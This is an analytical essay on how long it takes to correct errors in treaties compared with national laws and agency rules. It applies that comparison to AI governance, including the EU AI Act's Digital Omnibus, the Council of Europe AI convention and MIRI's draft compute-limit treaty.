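| Text | Signed or adopted | In force | Wait | Member states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single European Act | February 1986 | July 1987 | 16 months | 12 |
| Maastricht Treaty | February 1992 | November 1993 | 21 months | 12 |
| Amsterdam Treaty | October 1997 | May 1999 | 19 months | 15 |
| Nice Treaty | February 2001 | February 2003 | 23 months | 15 |
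| Constitution for Europe | October 2004 | Never | – | 25 |
| Lisbon Treaty | December 2007 | December 2009 | 24 months | 27 |
| Extra seats in the European Parliament | June 2010 | December 2011 | 17 months | 27 |
| Article 136 (eurozone rescue fund) | March 2011 | May 2013 | 25 months | 27 |
| AI Act | June 2024 | August 2024 | 7 weeks | 27 |
| Digital Omnibus on AI | 8 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 19 days | 27 |

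Unlike a regulation, a treaty change has to wait for ratification after it is signed. Even the protocol that temporarily added eighteen members to the European Parliament, which hardly anyone opposed, waited seventeen months. But the regulations were not always quicker to negotiate. The AI Act took more than three years to reach signature, partly because governments and Parliament disagreed about its scope and enforcement.

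This is fast for a treaty change. The waiting-time model used earlier for the Doha and Basel amendments gives an average wait of four to seven months per state for the last three treaty changes in the table, compared with six to seventeen years for the global amendments. EU governments negotiate treaty changes at the highest level and usually set a target date for ratification, so about two years may be near the fastest that a group of this size can manage if every member must ratify.

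*The Necessary Complexity of Consent* (Hodson and Maher, 2019) examines how member states approved EU treaties between 1950 and 2016. Ten parliamentary chambers approved the first treaty in the early 1950s. By 2016, a major revision needed approval from 44, and a referendum was possible or likely in 22 of the 28 member states. In 2010 and 2011, four treaty changes led to 105 national approval procedures.

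Governments have revised the EU treaties more than twenty times since 1951, though less often as referendums became more prominent. Parliaments and courts nearly always allowed revisions, and when voters rejected one, governments usually found a way around the result. Danish and Irish voters approved treaties at a second referendum after their countries won concessions. After French and Dutch voters rejected the proposed EU constitution in 2005, governments put much of its content into the Lisbon Treaty. Hodson and Maher conclude that complicated ratification has not produced gridlock. They think there is a case for making the treaties harder to change, because governments have been too ready to work around voters.

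The comparison between EU treaties and regulations involves the same governments but different subjects. The treaties mostly decide who has power over what, while regulations apply powers that governments have already handed over. So governments would probably revise the treaties more cautiously even if they needed only a majority vote.

Two narrower comparisons better isolate the effect of the rules. The first is between two treaties from the euro crisis. The Article 136 amendment needed ratification by all 27 EU members and took 25 months. The Fiscal Compact, a separate treaty on budget discipline that 25 of them signed in March 2012, needed ratification by only twelve of the seventeen eurozone countries and was in force ten months later. In the waiting-time model, the estimated average wait per state is slightly longer for the Compact, at about eight and a half months compared with six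 and a half for the amendment. The Compact still took effect sooner because it did not need ratification by the slowest countries. These included the Czech Republic, whose president refused to sign the Article 136 amendment and left it to his successor.

The second comparison involves no ratification. In July 2021 the Commission proposed several climate laws together. New emission limits for cars and a reform of the carbon market, which needed only a qualified majority, passed within two years. A revision of the EU's minimum energy taxes, which date from 2003, needed unanimity, and governments had still not agreed on it at the end of 2025. Tax laws have a unanimity rule because governments are more reluctant to give up control of tax than of most subjects. Still, ordinary EU legislation can be as hard to revise as a treaty when each government has a veto.

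### Statutes that outlive their technology

A statute can also stay in force long after its technical assumptions stop being true. The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 lets investigators obtain an email without a search warrant once a provider has stored it for more than 180 days. Storage was expensive in 1986, and Congress assumed that people who left messages on a server that long had abandoned them. Within twenty years, ordinary users were keeping all their email online.

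In 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant for emails of any age. The Senate never voted on the bill, and another version that the House passed in 2017 also failed in the Senate. As with many treaties, the rule had already weakened in practice while its text stayed the same. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant, and large email companies began to insist on one.

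Almost nobody in the House opposed this change, so disagreement over the goal does not explain why it failed. Objections from law enforcement agencies and a few senators were enough to stop the bill in the Senate, which had little time to spare.

Congress has also become worse at settling matters on which its members disagree. The political scientist Sarah Binder identifies the issues that newspaper editorials treated as important during each Congress and checks whether Congress passed laws to address them. By her estimate, the Congress of 2011–12 left nearly three-quarters of them unresolved. Her method counts any failure to legislate as deadlock, including failures that many voters welcomed.

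Congress can still act quickly when both parties want the same thing. The Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, became law in May 2025, eleven months after its sponsors introduced the first version.

EU legislation can also be hard to revise. In 2017 the Commission proposed replacing the EU's 2002 directive on privacy in electronic communications, the source of most cookie banners on European websites. Although no member state had a veto, governments and Parliament never agreed on a text, and the Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025.

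An old statute can stay usable if an agency can update the rules under it. A 1998 US law protects the personal data of children under thirteen, and Congress left the details to the Federal Trade Commission. In 2013 the agency extended its rule, without a new statute, to photographs, location data and the identifiers that track people between websites. The next update was much slower, with the agency asking for comments in July 2019 and the amended rule taking effect in June 2025.

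### Whether agency rule-making has ossified

The six years spent on one update support an old complaint about American agencies. In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that their rule-making had "ossified". Since the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts had begun to examine agencies' evidence and reasoning closely, while presidents and Congress had added requirements for economic analysis and White House review. An agency that expects a lawsuit has to answer every technical objection in advance, which can take years. McGarity thought agencies would respond by making fewer rules, relying on informal guidance, and leaving old rules alone to avoid repeating the process.

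The standard example is the US car safety agency. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst found in a 1990 book that the agency turned from writing rules to recalling defective cars after courts struck down some of its early standards. Recalls were easier to defend in court, but they probably did less for safety.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee used much larger samples to test the theory that extra procedures greatly delay rules or prevent them from being issued. In a 2010 article, they examined the federal government's own register of planned and completed rules from the early 1980s to the mid-2000s and found little sign of either effect. Some procedures were associated with faster completion, perhaps because they forced agencies to plan, although the advantage shrank as procedures accumulated.

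Their second study, published in 2012, went back further, covering only the Interior Department's rules from 1950 to 1990. That period included years before courts and presidents added most of the extra requirements. After the requirements were added, the department continued to issue large numbers of rules fairly quickly. Yackee and Yackee concluded that ossification was neither as serious nor as widespread as most scholars believed.

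Another law professor, Richard Pierce, replied that they had measured the wrong rules. Most agency rules are routine, and nobody sues over them. The theory is about the few rules that have large economic effects and determined opponents, and those rules hardly affect an average over thousands. Pierce also thought Interior was a poor choice of department because it issues few such rules.

Studies of important rules do find long delays. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 major rules and found that they took about four years on average, with one taking nearly fourteen. In 2012 it found that 58 workplace safety and health standards issued since 1981 had taken an average of seven years and nine months, with the slowest taking nineteen years. The office chose these rules because they were significant, so its findings are weak evidence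 of how long ordinary rules take.

Most of this evidence concerns how long agencies take to make rules, but the comparison with treaties depends on how often agencies revise them. *Dynamic Rulemaking* (2017), by Wendy Wagner, Thomas McGarity and two colleagues, studied revision directly. It followed 183 rules made by three agencies, which regulate the environment, workplaces and communications, and found 462 later revisions, about two and a half per rule. The agencies often revised rules at the request of affected companies, without being legally required to.

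The difference in speed between revising treaties and revising domestic regulation is therefore smaller than it seems. Agencies revise ordinary rules often and easily, but a contested change with large sums at stake can take as long as ratifying a treaty amendment. Changing an AI threshold could fall into either group. Raising it from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶, which would remove thousands of harmless models from inspection, would please the companies that build them and might pass in a year. Lowering a threshold to cover the largest companies' models would almost certainly be challenged in court.

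| Instrument | Who must agree to a change | Time taken in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The President | One day |
| Agency rule exempt from public comment | The agency | One day for the chip export rule |
| Ordinary agency rule | The agency, usually after White House review, and a court if someone sues | Months for routine rules, four to eight years on average for contested ones |
| Statute | Majorities in each chamber (often three-fifths in the US Senate) and usually the head of government or state | A week in Colorado, 8 months for the Omnibus, never for the 180-day email rule |

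The order in the table is only a tendency. Colorado's legislators postponed a statute in a week, while the Federal Trade Commission needed six years to update a rule. The instruments at the top of the table can also do less. For example, an executive order mainly directs the government's own agencies and can place duties on companies only where a statute already allows it.

### Revision and correction

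A quick revision may correct a rule, but it may also weaken the rule or abandon its purpose. Comparing the treaty amendments that took decades with the AI rules that changed overnight therefore requires knowing how many of the quick changes were corrections.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order because he disagreed with its approach, not to correct a mistake. He had promised to do so during the election campaign and needed no new fact about AI to justify it. It is less clear whether repealing the export rule corrected a mistake or reflected different goals. The Commerce Department said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries, which even the officials who wrote it might consider a mistake. But chip companies had campaigned against the rule, and the new administration wanted to sell more chips abroad.

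The Digital Omnibus can be read either way. The main reason to call it a correction is that the standards were late. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the delays had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". Legislators in 2024 had planned for companies to have standards before the duties began, so they would presumably have chosen a later date had they known about the delays. The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent. These "nudification" apps had spread more widely than legislators anticipated.

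Critics regard the revision of the EU's 2024 AI Act as a retreat under pressure. The law firm Slaughter and May described "intense lobbying" to delay the high-risk duties. Days before the Commission published its plans, more than a hundred civil society groups warned that its wider package of digital reforms would roll back fundamental rights. Some of the changes had nothing to do with late standards. For example, companies originally had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to use it, but now need only take measures to support that. Whatever the reason for the delay, if a faulty system rejects someone's job application in early 2027, that person will lack protections that were due to apply by then under the original Act.

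Parliament and the governments limited some of the Commission's changes. The Commission had proposed that companies no longer register systems they judged exempt from the high-risk rules. Parliament and the governments kept the registration duty and only shortened the form. They also set fixed start dates, where the Commission's date had depended on when standards were ready. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI Act delays and changes open door*, had listed unclear deadlines among the new problems the proposal would create for companies.

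A third group thinks the Omnibus corrected too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU only postponed the problem. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published just one of the standards for high-risk systems. If the rest are not ready by the fixed date of December 2027, the EU will have to amend the Act again or let the duties begin without them.

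The postponement looks like a correction, because it responded to something legislators had not foreseen and kept the duties in place. Weakening the training duty looks more like a change of mind, because legislators knew in 2024 that the original duty would cost small companies money, and by 2026 they were less willing to impose that cost.

Easy revision is therefore an advantage only if the original rule was likely enough to be wrong. Suppose a national rule and a treaty set the same threshold for eight years, and that a good threshold produces 10 units of benefit a year and a bad one produces none. If the threshold is bad, the national rule is corrected after one year and the treaty only after eight, so the treaty produces 70 fewer units. If the threshold is good, the treaty keeps it for all eight years, but a new government has a one-in-four chance of scrapping the national rule after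 four, for an expected loss of 10 units. The national rule is then better if the chance that the threshold is bad is above one in eight. If a new government were certain to scrap a good rule after four years, the expected loss would rise to 40 units, and the chance of a bad threshold would have to exceed about 36 per cent.

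## How long an error in an AI treaty would last

The eight-year delay in that example was an assumption. Nobody has yet amended an AI treaty, because the first binding one is not in force. But the amendment clauses in its published text, and in public drafts of much stricter agreements, give some idea of how long an error in each would last.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The convention aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the European Union, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).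 To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. Even if enough signatories ratified in December 2026, the convention would not bind anyone before April 2027.

Under Article 28, any party may propose an amendment, as may the conference of the parties or the Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the Council of Europe's member states. If the committee approves the text, the amendment enters into force thirty days after every party has accepted it. Every party therefore has a veto, including those with no seat on the committee, such as the United States if it ratified.

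Suppose all 21 signatories join the convention and then agree to amend it. If each takes four years on average to accept, the last acceptance would come after about 14.6 years under the waiting-time model. If each takes about six months, as EU governments did with recent changes to the EU treaties, the wait would be under two years. If one party never accepts, the amendment never takes effect, as happened with the 1999 amendments to Convention 108.

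The modernised Convention 108, also a Council of Europe treaty, has an amendment article worded almost the same as the AI convention's, but with an extra paragraph. It lets the Committee of Ministers decide unanimously that a particular amendment will enter into force three years after it opens for acceptance, unless a party objects. A party that is slow to accept can therefore delay the amendment by at most three years, but a party that objects can still block it until it accepts. Nobody can use this procedure yet, because the protocol that creates it does not have enough ratifications. Governments signed the AI convention six years after the extra paragraph was written, but did not include it.

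The omission matters less than it might, because the AI convention contains little that could go out of date. Article 8, for example, requires "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks", and what counts as adequate can change as AI does. The convention also requires each party to assess for itself whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, and does not list any forbidden uses.

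The parties have still more freedom in how they regulate private companies. Under Article 3, each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it may change its declaration at any time. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU declared that it would apply the obligations by implementing its AI Act. Ten weeks after the EU ratified the convention, the Digital Omnibus postponed some of the Act's main duties. This also changed how the EU will carry out the convention, and no other signatory had to agree to it.

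Some parts of the convention are as hard to change as Article 28 suggests. Article 2 defines an AI system, and Article 3 excludes national defence. If most parties decided that excluding military AI was a mistake, they would need every party's consent to bring it into the convention. They could instead conclude a separate protocol among themselves, since the preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. An unhappy party could leave on three months' notice. Mistakes in the wording are easier to fix. In April 2025, less than eight months after the signing ceremony, the Committee of Ministers approved corrections to the French text without amending the convention.

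The drawback of such a flexible convention is that it settles few questions. For example, a government can't determine from the text whether a rival's rules for AI companies are strict enough.

### A draft treaty with fixed limits

Precise limits are harder to keep up to date. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty based on such limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe.

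The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. For models that already exist, it bans further training above 10²³. Runs above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. These limits are low. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they consider a limit set too high far worse than one set too low.

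An Executive Council would govern the agreement by consensus. Its only members would initially be the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* says this might never change. Under Article XIV, an amendment would take effect as soon as both governments agreed to it, without ratification by the other parties. Those parties could send the council recommendations, but it could reject them.

A separate technical body could change the computing limits without an amendment, but either government could veto its decisions. If waiting would endanger security, the body's head could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

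In theory, two governments could correct a bad limit for the whole world in an afternoon, while the Digital Omnibus took eight months. But they could move that quickly only if they agreed, and the US Senate might insist on voting on any amendment to the main text.

Scher and colleagues regard the consensus rule as a strength, because it makes the agreement "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds". If a limit on training is all that prevents a catastrophe, one government that loses patience should not be able to lift it. A stable limit also gives each side more reason to make sacrifices, as in Boockmann and Thurner's argument for the veto. Scher and colleagues add that careful review protects the public from overzealous officials who might impose pointless restrictions. They provide for a conference every three years to examine how the agreement is working, and say the interval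 may need to be shorter.

But a consensus rule makes a limit as hard to tighten as to relax. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, as developers find better methods. A limit meant to hold AI below a fixed level of danger would have to fall at the same rate. Suppose the limit is set at 10²⁴, which one of the two governments thinks is right, while the other would have preferred 10²⁵. A year later, the first government wants about 3 × 10²³ and the second wants 3 × 10²⁴. The second government's figure is still above the existing limit, so it vetoes any reduction. More than two years pass before both want a lower limit, and by then a model trained at 10²⁴ is as capable as one that needed 10²⁵ at the start. The thirty-day emergency power would not help for long. The draft also restricts research into more efficient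 training methods, which is meant to slow the fall in the computing needed.

The draft also blocks most informal ways around an outdated rule. Parties to the sixty-state inspection treaty might loosen their threshold slightly by counting an 8-bit operation as a fraction of a larger one, but MIRI's draft counts each low-precision operation in full. A state may withdraw on twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and the remaining parties could still use force if it tried to build superintelligence. Withdrawing would therefore not free a government from a limit that was too strict.

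### Limits that loosen or expire

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that proposals like MIRI's contain little about how the restrictions would end. Finke distinguishes relaxation conditions, which raise the limit once some specified thing has happened, from termination conditions, which end the agreement for good. None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke reviewed, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change, names an achievement that would end it. They mostly deal with states that want to leave early.

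A relaxation condition is a correction that the parties agree on in advance. If they can specify in the original treaty what would make a higher limit safe, they don't have to reopen the text when that happens. Choosing the condition is the hard part. Finke judges possible conditions mainly by how accurately they track the danger, but also by how easily governments could verify them, how much sovereignty they leave to each state, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully.

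An expiry date is simple to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research is a better guide, though governments could argue for years about whether there had been enough. If the limit were to end after a period without serious AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep it could cause one on purpose. Companies that wanted the limit lifted would work to meet the wording of any condition, whether or not that served its purpose.

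Nobody can yet write a good condition for relaxing the limit, so Finke recommends putting off the choice. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions. If the parties could not agree on them by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

With such a deadline, an error can last at most five years, or seven with the extension, however hard the treaty is to amend. The same deadline applies to a limit that is working well. If the main governments deadlock, the limit stays in place under MIRI's draft but eventually ends under Finke's plan, much as disagreement at the WTO ended the ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions. Finke also warns that companies expecting the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing to expand, which would make the limit harder to enforce just before it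 ended.

Finke would let a party leave sooner in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice. Finke bases the period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement began to catch up, the parties would need time to respond before it finished building. If no outside country could realistically develop the most advanced AI, Finke would leave out the exit clause. One reason is the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited its parties' warships for about fourteen years before any of them could end it. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty lapsed for all parties at the end of 1936.

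### One institution or several

MIRI's technical body and Finke's new organisation would each be the single institution responsible for a rule that applies almost everywhere. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) studied the history of other international bodies in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* They found that centralisation has some advantages, including more political power and less duplicated work, but also two drawbacks that affect how long errors last.

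First, central institutions take a long time to set up. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to negotiate a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The trade talks that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to cut tariffs by 38 per cent. The later talks also covered services and patents, so the number of parties explains only part of the difference. A rule that takes seven years to negotiate may be out of date when it takes effect.

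The second drawback of a central institution is brittleness. The features that keep it stable can also prevent it from adapting, so that, as Cihon and colleagues write, "the regime might break before it bends". Companies need to lobby only one body. If that body fails publicly, governments may lose confidence in later and better proposals, and if it survives without being effective, it can obstruct those proposals. Separate institutions are less vulnerable because they would all have to fail at once.

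Separate rules also make errors easier to notice. If sixty countries all inspect models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, nobody can see what would have happened with a different threshold. If twenty use 10²⁴, twenty use 10²⁵ and twenty use 10²⁶, inspectors can soon compare their records to see whether those using the lowest threshold find dangers that the others miss. The disadvantage is that a company that wants to avoid inspection could train its model in a country with the highest threshold.

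Cihon and colleagues think that central institutions need not be brittle, and that this depends mainly on the details of their design. They suggest expiry dates, periodic renegotiation, rules based on principles, and structures that governments can add to later. The AI convention relies on principles, and Finke's plan relies on an expiry date. MIRI's draft provides for conferences every three years, which are a weaker safeguard because the United States and China can ignore what the other parties conclude there.

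### Whether one country can correct the error alone

How much a treaty's rigidity matters depends on whether its rules are too weak or too strict. Suppose a treaty requires companies to test each new model for at least thirty hours, and sixty turn out to be necessary. Any party can require sixty hours in its own law as soon as its legislature agrees, so it has little need to amend the treaty to protect its own people. Article 22 of the AI convention confirms that parties may grant wider protection than the convention does.

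A country that relaxes an overly strict treaty rule at home breaches the treaty. If a treaty bans training above 10²⁴ operations when 10²⁵ would have been safe, a country cannot lawfully raise the limit in its own statute, however easy that statute is to amend, until the treaty changes or the country leaves it. The same is true of a duty that is too heavy, such as a duty to inspect thousands of harmless models.

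A cap that is too loose looks like the weak minimum, because every party is free to set a lower one. But this freedom helps much less if the danger crosses borders. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing more powerful models, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China stopped together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A government that tightens the cap alone therefore bears the full burden for a short delay. It needs the others to change their rules too, so the treaty's amendment procedure matters again.

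The correct threshold may also change while the parties are amending the treaty. In the inspection treaty example, the threshold was set at 10²⁴ operations but should have been 10²⁶. Suppose the parties want to inspect every model above a fixed level of danger, and the computing needed to reach that level falls by two-thirds each year. The correct threshold then falls to 10²⁴ in a little over four years, which removes the original error without an amendment. After five years, it is about 4 × 10²³. An amendment raising the threshold to 10²⁶ at that point would replace one that was about two and a half times too high with one that was more than 240 times too high.

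As with the EU's threshold, the answer would differ if the aim were to single out the few most advanced models. Either way, parties to a treaty that is slow to amend would do better to adopt a formula or a schedule of future values than to replace one fixed number with another.

### The delay in terms of AI progress

AI can change a great deal in five years, which is a short time for a treaty amendment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that time horizons on its tasks, which mainly involve software, double about every 3.6 months.

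| Time to correct a rule | A change that took about this long | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | The Digital Omnibus on AI, from proposal to entry into force | 2.2 | 5-fold |
| 2 years | Recent EU treaty changes, from signature to entry into force | 6.7 | 100-fold |
| 5 years | Slightly under the modelled wait for three-fourths of sixty parties to ratify | 16.7 | 100,000-fold |

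These figures illustrate how much change a rule could face before it is corrected, and are not a forecast. The best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026, and sixteen or seventeen more doublings would raise that to nearly three million hours, or about 1,400 years of full-time work. Nobody has tested a model on a task that long, and it is unclear what the measurement would mean. The trend could also slow long before then.

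However, the ratio between the delays does not depend on the pace. If time horizons doubled every 7.2 months instead, each delay would span half as many doublings, and a five-year correction would still span seven and a half times as many as an eight-month one. At the current pace, MIRI's review conferences would be ten doublings apart. That figure overstates the problem for MIRI's draft, because METR measured the trend without the draft's limits in place, and an agreement that worked would slow it. A treaty that only required inspections would not slow the trend.

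Errors in numerical limits and in lists of dangerous abilities are the most likely to grow worse as AI improves. New models, for example, may have dangerous abilities that nobody thought to list. Other errors, such as a definition that accidentally covers spreadsheet software, do about the same harm each year.

### When the gap is large, small or reversed

The number of parties and the amendment procedure determine much of the delay between an amendment's adoption and its entry into force. The next table shows how long this delay would be. Slow governments take four years on average to ratify, and quick ones take six months.

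| Procedure | 2 parties | 20 parties | 60 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must ratify, slow governments | 6 years | 14 years | 19 years |
| All must ratify, quick governments | 9 months | 22 months | 28 months |
| Three-fourths must ratify, slow governments | 6 years | 5.3 years | 5.4 years |
| Three-fourths must ratify, quick governments | 9 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Tacit acceptance, as in the 1968 road traffic convention | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
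| Adjustment, as in the Montreal Protocol | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

If every party must ratify an amendment, going from two parties to sixty makes the wait about three times as long, while going from quick governments to slow ones makes it eight times as long. A small treaty whose parties give amendments low priority can therefore take longer to correct than a large one whose parties treat them as urgent. The table assumes that no government refuses to ratify.

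By comparison, the Digital Omnibus entered into force 19 days after its signature. So all these treaty procedures are slower than national law or EU legislation at this stage, by anywhere from a few months to nearly two decades.

How much of that difference a country would feel depends on the kind of rule.

| Rule and error | What one party can do alone | Gap between treaty and national law |
|---|---|---|
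| A general duty that needs a new reading | Apply the duty differently | Small |
| A minimum that is too weak, with harm mostly at home | Pass a stricter law | Small |
| A cap that is too loose, with danger that crosses borders | Set a lower cap, to little effect | Large, unless the other parties follow |
| A cap or duty that is too strict and that only all parties together can change | Leave the treaty, if it allows that | Largest |
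| A cap that is too strict and that a small council can change | Try to persuade the council | Small if its members agree, unlimited if they do not |
| A technical figure that the parties can adjust without ratification | Propose an adjustment | Small, and sometimes reversed |

The AI convention mostly belongs in the first two rows. Despite the hard veto in Article 28, an error in it would probably do little more damage than the same error in a national statute. A sixty-party treaty with the same amendment clause and a strict numerical cap would be in the fourth row. If its governments were slow, a mistaken cap could last 19 years after they had all agreed to change it, more than 25 times as long as the EU needed for the entire Omnibus.

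MIRI's draft is in the fifth row, so its correction time is the hardest to estimate. It depends on relations between two governments, which could change completely during the life of the agreement. Proposals to update the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists stalled once Russia's relations with the other members broke down. A council of two would have no outvoted minority and would not have to wait for slow parliaments in other countries, but one quarrel could stop every correction at once.

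A treaty is quicker to correct than a national rule when the treaty lets its parties adjust a figure quickly and companies fight the national rule in court. A Montreal Protocol adjustment takes effect six months after it is circulated, while American workplace safety standards take nearly eight years on average. The real difference is smaller, because the same companies would also lobby governments before an adjustment was agreed, and that could take years.

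A treaty may also be quicker when the aim is to correct the error in every country. Suppose there is no treaty, and sixty countries have each copied the threshold of 10²⁴ from one influential statute. If they take eight months on average to amend their laws, the last correction would come after just over three years under the waiting-time model, and some legislatures would probably never amend theirs. A treaty adjustment would take effect in all sixty countries six months after it was circulated. But the parties might need a year or more to agree on the new figure, so a country with a quick legislature would probably fix its own law sooner without the treaty.
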